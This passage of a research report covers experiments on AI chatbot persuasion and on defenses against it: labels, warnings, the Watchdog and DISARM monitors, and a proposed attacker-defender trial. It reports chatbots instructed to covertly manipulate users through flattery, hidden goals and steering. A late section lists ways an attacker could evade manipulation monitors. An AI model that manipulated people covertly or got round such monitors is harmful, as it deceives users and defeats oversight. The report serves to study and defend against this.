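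In the final test, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The test measured behavior, which matters because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on actions. But a pound that someone has just received is easy to give away, and the canvassers had to type, without the voice and face they would normally rely on.

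### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. A median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first.

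Earlier studies had followed people for a shorter time and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments on policy issues, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists a study in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted at two months. The effect may fade faster in politics, since people keep hearing about the subject from others. A campaign would get the most from such conversations in the last days before a vote, when opponents have the least time to answer.

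### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all of these experiments, people had agreed to spend several minutes discussing a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that argued only when the subject came up naturally. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used this chatbot, which secretly argued against their view of an economic policy. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

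Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, so the covert effect may well be zero.

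The gap probably arose because the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet gives it none, and a user who brings up the economy probably wants an answer to some other question. Fading would widen the gap, because an argument from the first week had almost two months to wear off, while the open conversation came at the end. Openness itself is unlikely to explain the difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive, although the secretive chatbot in the book-buying experiment did worse than the open one.

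The average could also hide a larger effect on a few people. If only one user in ten raised the subject, and the chatbot moved each of them by 10 points, the average would still be 1 point. That would be less comforting than a tiny effect on everyone, because the people who talk politics with a chatbot would be the ones at risk. The trial also covered only one policy, and a chatbot could bring up the subject itself instead of waiting for users to do so, though they would then be more likely to notice.

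### From the experiment to the electorate

Those who expect serious harm can point to chatbots that are cheap to run, can argue indefinitely, and were more persuasive than the best people researchers could find. A policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI institute, warns that covert manipulation by AI could reverse the results of close elections. Even a 1-point shift would matter if it applied to a whole electorate, since moving 1 percent of voters from one side to the other changes the margin by 2 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that if every campaign can use the same few models, power may shift to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

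Many voters also start the conversation themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans ask chatbots about elections and that some chatbots recommend candidates. People who ask a chatbot how to vote give it the kind of attention that participants gave the open conversation in the eight-week trial.

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI comments in a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds and mark the comments that succeed. The Decoder reports success rates of 17 to 18 percent for two versions of the AI, compared with about 3 percent for human users. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash. The experiment shows that strong effects are possible outside a paid survey, but hardly any other place online attracts people who ask to be contradicted.

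*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that tried to reach voters in 2026 with chatbots able to hold thousands of text conversations a day. In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by the 12.9 points found in the debating experiments, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about a fifth of a point. In a very close race, a campaign might still find that worth the small cost of the texts.

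Tadepalli goes further and argues that the midterm results show no sign of AI persuasion. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots because it concerns advertisements, and because too many other things affect an election for a polling error to show the effect of any one of them.

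The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than human efforts. It gives three reasons why manipulation might be harder in the real world than in a laboratory. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose by changing their minds wrongly, and rival messages may limit the effect of any one source. The 1.7 percent reply rate and the covert trial both support the first reason. The donation experiment provides little evidence about the second, because the stakes never exceeded a pound.

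Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. In a presidential race, where both sides have money and voters hear from both daily, equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. Voters have less protection in a local referendum where only one side can pay for a campaign. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates that a chatbot can also lose its audience's trust, so an operator that openly took sides would probably persuade fewer of its opponents.

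The need to get people's attention therefore limits outsiders much more than it limits the companies whose chatbots people already use, because a campaign has to get a stranger to answer a text and a company can wait for its users to ask. The covert trial is the best evidence so far on what such a company could achieve, but eight weeks with a general assistant is a mild version of the long relationship with an AI companion that Barnes feared. None of these experiments used a companion to try to change anyone's political views.

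## Warnings, labels and monitoring tools tested on people

The simplest way to protect people from a persuasive chatbot is to tell them they are talking to an AI. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots to design them so that people learn this by the first interaction at the latest. The article also requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and visible labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. Companies had until December 2 to add the marks to systems already on the market, according to the European Commission (2026).

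### Labels that identify an AI

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list manipulation at scale among the risks that these obligations should reduce. A company need not notify people that they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that there must be "almost no doubt left". A chatbot on a shop's help page therefore needs a notice even if most customers would guess that it is an AI.

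In the last week of July, days before the duty began, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested whether such a notice reduces persuasion. In their study, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and another saw a card reading "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner during it. Opinions moved 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it, and the researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

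Of the people who saw the label, 98 percent remembered it, but it gave them no new information, since at least 98 percent of every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 percent of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one.

A label might matter more on a written message, because readers are less likely to know who wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favor of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Of those told nothing, 39 percent thought the author was human and 31 percent thought it was an AI. The AI label therefore gave many people new information, and nearly 95 percent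 of those who saw it believed it. But the messages moved opinions by about 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Even an informative label may not affect how persuasive an argument is. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that arguments based on evidence depend little on who makes them, and that a label could matter more for personal stories. Older people's views did shift about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert. Earlier research was mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, but people's judgments of an argument don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that labels on synthetic posts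 in social media feeds changed what people believed about AI's involvement but hardly changed how they engaged with the posts.

A label could still help someone who thinks a chatbot is a person, as in a romance scam, but the criminals who run these scams won't add one. The law also has gaps. The European Commission says that private individuals who make deepfakes for personal reasons and post them on social media don't have to label them, and that platforms have no duty under Article 50 if they only pass on AI content.

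### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same card as the second, plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specified position, persuade with facts and evidence, and not reveal its goal. This group moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as the others. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. These participants argued back more, rated the chatbot as more manipulative and favored stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, but they were not significantly angrier.

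The card revealed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal may have put people off more than learning that it had a goal. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, and a dishonest one could show people milder instructions than the real ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but do require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they chose their audience.

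Article 50 requires less than this. According to the Commission's guidelines, AI agents that deal with people on someone's behalf must disclose whom they act for, but not what they have been told to achieve. Naming the client may not be enough. All three groups in the British experiment knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, and the first two still moved by about 13 points. But the campaign was unnamed, and people might react more strongly to one they already dislike.

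### General warnings

A warning can also work without revealing anything about a particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short paragraph before a political conversation with a chatbot. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle.

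Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's answers by 48.1 percent. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the chatbot would take, but adding this information worked no better than the general warning alone.

The size of the reduction is uncertain, partly because it depends on how the topics are weighted. Measured in points, people without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 and warnings cut that by 2.06, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The percentage may also be too low, because part of the 8.42 points was probably not persuasion. People with extreme opinions tend to give somewhat milder answers when asked again, and this effect can't be separated out because every participant talked to a persuasive chatbot.

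These studies also do not show whether a warning helps people judge advice better or only makes them harder to persuade, because none of the chatbots was a neutral adviser. If people who had read the warning also ignored good advice, the warning would be much less useful.

### Why the label failed in the bookshop

In the sponsored-books experiment, the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who chose a promoted title by 34.4 percentage points compared with the neutral one. A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered that share by only 5.7 points. Halving the chatbot's effect would have meant a drop of about 17 points, but judging by the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report, a drop of more than about 12.5 is unlikely. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the warning and label did so much less than the political warnings.

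One reason may be that the tasks were different. Voters already have an opinion and lose nothing by keeping it, while shoppers want a suggestion and have little reason to turn down a good novel just because it's sponsored. People might resist more if the sponsored product were clearly worse.

The disclosures also differed. The shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote some of the books, but not what methods it would use. People are also used to scrolling past the word "Sponsored" on web pages. When the researchers later revealed the purpose of the experiment, people who had seen the warning were as likely as the others to give up their book for a dollar, which suggests that the warning made little impression. If familiarity is part of the reason, warnings about political chatbots may also lose their effect once people see them every day.

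### Teaching people the tricks in advance

A more thorough form of warning teaches people how manipulation works before they encounter it. Psychologists call this inoculation, because people see a weakened version of a manipulative message and learn to resist the real thing. In the game *Bad News*, for example, players pose as producers of misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved judgment without causing general distrust. But it also cites five studies with 7,286 people, in which learning to identify emotional manipulation did not make people better at telling true from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

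*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a briefing about how misinformation is written, using both language models and 749 American adults. Overall, the briefing improved judgement without increasing cynicism. Most research on such briefings concerns posts and news claims. Manipulation is harder to guard against in a conversation with a chatbot, because manipulative replies come mixed with useful ones and the chatbot can respond to doubts.

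### A watchdog beside the chat

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor that appears as a cartoon dog next to a chatbot conversation. After each reply, a separate language model checks whether the reply is manipulative. If it flags the reply, the dog barks, names the suspected trick and asks a question meant to make the user reconsider. The monitor does not change the chatbot's reply.

The researchers tested it on 150 Americans, in five groups of 30, who used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use one of five tricks: flattering the user, favoring a brand, claiming human memories, raising a topic nobody had asked about, or encouraging something harmful. Participants then accepted or declined its suggestion, and they could flag any reply they found manipulative.

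| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the easily dismissed warning made a statistically significant difference. In one task, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another nearby. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13 percent of those who got the warning. Because the groups were so small, the true reduction in people following the chatbot's steering could be anywhere from about 8 to 28 percentage points, and the results are too imprecise to rank the four kinds of protection.

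Across the whole experiment, 80 percent of people never flagged a manipulative reply. The easily dismissed warning changed what people did, but they didn't flag noticeably more replies or report more manipulation afterwards. Flattery was especially hard to notice. People flagged it 4 percent of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77 percent of the time.

### How often the watchdog barks at nothing

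To choose the model behind the dog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave nine freely downloadable models a definition of each trick and tested them on 90 replies. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the script 92 percent of the time, but only about 80 percent of the time in the experiment itself. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, the model missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted tricks and flagged 4.1 of the other 18 replies, so about a third of its warnings were false. A few of those replies may have contained unplanned tricks, but people who checked a sample found a trick in only 2 percent of such replies.

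The monitor gave one false warning for every two correct ones, which may be tolerable, but that ratio depends on how common manipulation is, and more than a third of the replies in this experiment were manipulative. If only one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, a monitor with the same error rates would give about 260 false warnings for every correct one. A user would see about six false warnings in a conversation as long as the one in the experiment and would probably turn the monitor off within a day.

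### Disclosures taken from the manipulator's own plan

The largest reduction came from DISARM, an interface that explains each manipulative reply. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested it with 488 Americans, who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a small tag on each manipulative reply. When they clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the trick and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve.

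These disclosures reduced the shift in people's beliefs toward the chatbot's goal by 78 percent, from 15.3 points to 3.3. Many people kept cooperating anyway. About 40 percent of the messages from people who saw the disclosures contained no pushback, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives. The researchers worry that such an interface could make people feel safe enough to continue a conversation they should leave.

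DISARM's interface took its explanations from a plan that a real monitor would not have. The chatbot wrote this plan before each reply, naming the trick and the hidden motive. The researchers also tried to identify the tricks from the text alone. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two of the researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 when they labeled the same 100 replies. A language model scored at most 0.11 against them, so the team gave up on that approach.

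People who checked the Watchdog conversations agreed much more closely on whether a reply contained a trick (kappa of 0.78), probably because the manipulation was more obvious. A chatbot that claims to remember the smell of bread in Paris is easy to catch. DISARM's chatbot drew on 17 tactics, and the researchers had made it subtler after people in a pilot study saw through it. Current monitors may therefore work best on the manipulation that people need the least help spotting.

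A law could require operators to give monitors access to a chatbot's instructions or plans, which would partly restore DISARM's advantage. That access would not help with systems that need no stated plan to influence people, such as the political chatbots that wrote a dozen replies and sent the one most likely to change the user's mind, or a model that learned from people's ratings to flatter them.

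### Automated inoculation and rebuttal

*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses AI to prepare defenses against manipulation. One program writes manipulative versions of a text, another identifies the techniques, a third rewrites the text to resist them and a fourth evaluates the result. The researchers tested parts of the system on an existing collection of artificial texts, without human readers. The programs readily found appeals to authority and fear but often failed to recognize a red herring or an attack on someone's reputation. The evaluation relied on software that scored qualities such as sadness and moral tone, so it can't show whether the rewritten texts would make anyone harder to manipulate.

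There is much better evidence that AI can argue people out of a false belief. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted. In 2025 Esther Boissin and others found that such conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

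A rebuttal can therefore repair some of the damage after manipulation has succeeded, if the person agrees to the conversation and someone knows which belief to correct. But general warnings about AI may make such rebuttals less effective. Orchinik and Rand note that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, whatever it argues for. Reading their warning once barely changed people's general trust in AI, but years of such warnings might make people ignore accurate corrections from AI too.

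### What an attacker would do about these defenses

All these results call for caution because no persuader in the trials of labels, warnings and monitors had a chance to adapt to the defense. Spam filters that did well on stored mail could fail once spammers began testing messages against them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately kept the chatbot from knowing what the user had seen. DISARM's chatbot had instructions to back off when people resisted, while a real fraudster would be more likely to try another approach.

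An attacker could respond to each defense differently:

- A chatbot could answer a general warning by agreeing with it, praising the user's caution and offering sources that all support one side.
- A campaign could tell its chatbot to "help voters compare the candidates" and rely on training to make it favor one of them. The disclosed instructions would then look harmless.
- An attacker could download the model behind a monitor such as the Watchdog and rewrite replies until it stopped objecting, as publishers can do with ads and an ad blocker.
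- A hostile chatbot could fill its replies with harmless phrases that trigger warnings, until the user switches the monitor off, much like the attack that made a spam filter block good mail.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings, though changing a warning's appearance slows this down. The trials of chatbot warnings lasted less than an hour, and none tested whether people got used to the warnings.

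### A test in which both sides learn

A more realistic test would let attackers and defenders take turns, as they do with spam. It could work as follows:

1. Volunteers use an assistant for their own tasks for at least six months. Most conversations contain no manipulation, so correct warnings are as rare as they would be in ordinary life. Volunteers may turn the defense off, and the researchers record when they do.
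2. An attacking team gets the current defense to experiment with and trains its chatbot on whatever moves people despite it.
3. The defending team studies those conversations and retrains its monitor or rewrites its warnings. Then the attackers get another turn.
4. In some conversations, the assistant argues honestly for something, such as a medical checkup or the better of two savings accounts. The researchers count how often the defense raises an alarm and how often people reject the advice because of it.

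The results would need two scores. Suppose a chatbot moves people by *E* without the defense and by *E*′ with it. Then

share of persuasion blocked = 1 − *E*′ / *E*

The researchers would calculate separately how much manipulation and how much honest argument a defense blocks. A defense that blocks half of the manipulation and a tenth of the honest argument has made people better judges, while one that blocks half of both has only made them more stubborn. The researchers would also need to score each round separately, because an average could hide a period in which the attackers were winning. In simulations of spam filtering, the contest never settled down, so no final round would give a lasting answer.

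Such a test is affordable. With about 500 people per group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could estimate the effect of showing the instructions to within about 2.4 points. Researchers would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point drop in the defense's effectiveness between two rounds. With a protected and an unprotected group in each round, the test would need about 5,300 people, far fewer than the nearly 77,000 in the largest experiment on political chatbots. But six months of participation would cost more per person than one conversation, and comparing more rounds would take more people.

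Ethics would restrict the test more than cost would. Researchers can't spend months pushing volunteers toward bad investments, so they would have to use small stakes and explain the experiment to the volunteers afterwards. They would also have to decide in advance which arguments count as honest. This is fairly easy for arguments about savings accounts but not for arguments about immigration, so they would need to report results on contested political questions separately.

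### Who would run the monitor

A monitor has to read everything a user and a chatbot write to each other. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of people rated such conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and argue that a monitor should run on the user's own device. But their prototype ran on their own server, and its model is too large for an ordinary phone. A smaller model would be weaker than most chatbots it monitored, but the experiment with AI "wardens" suggests that a weaker model can still help.

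The records would also be useful to a manipulator. In the Watchdog experiment, people who expressed more trust in AI followed more of the chatbot's steering and noticed less manipulation. A company that stored the conversations could work out which users are easiest to influence. A monitor can also steer people, because it comments on a chatbot's answer while they are deciding what to do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to check the monitor as well as the chatbot.

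The chatbot's operator is best placed to provide a monitor. It has the conversations and the chatbot's instructions, and it can stop a reply before anyone reads it. But it would be judging its own product, and if it sells advertising, it could lose money by judging strictly. A browser maker can read conversations on the web, but the largest one, Google, also sells advertising and runs a chatbot. An independent company has no such conflict, but its browser extension could not read conversations in a phone app. Lawmakers could require chatbot operators to open conversations to a monitor of the user's choice, much as European banks have to share account data with services their customers authorize.

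Someone would also have to pay for an independent monitor. Subscriptions would probably attract cautious people more than those who trust AI most and notice manipulation least. Employers have a reason to protect their purchasing staff, and banks might pay to prevent fraud, especially in Britain, where they have to refund many victims. Nobody has a similar financial reason to protect voters' opinions. A government could pay, but if a state-funded monitor flagged one party's chatbot more often than another's, it would be accused of political bias, as Gmail's spam filter has been. People would also object to the state reading voters' conversations.
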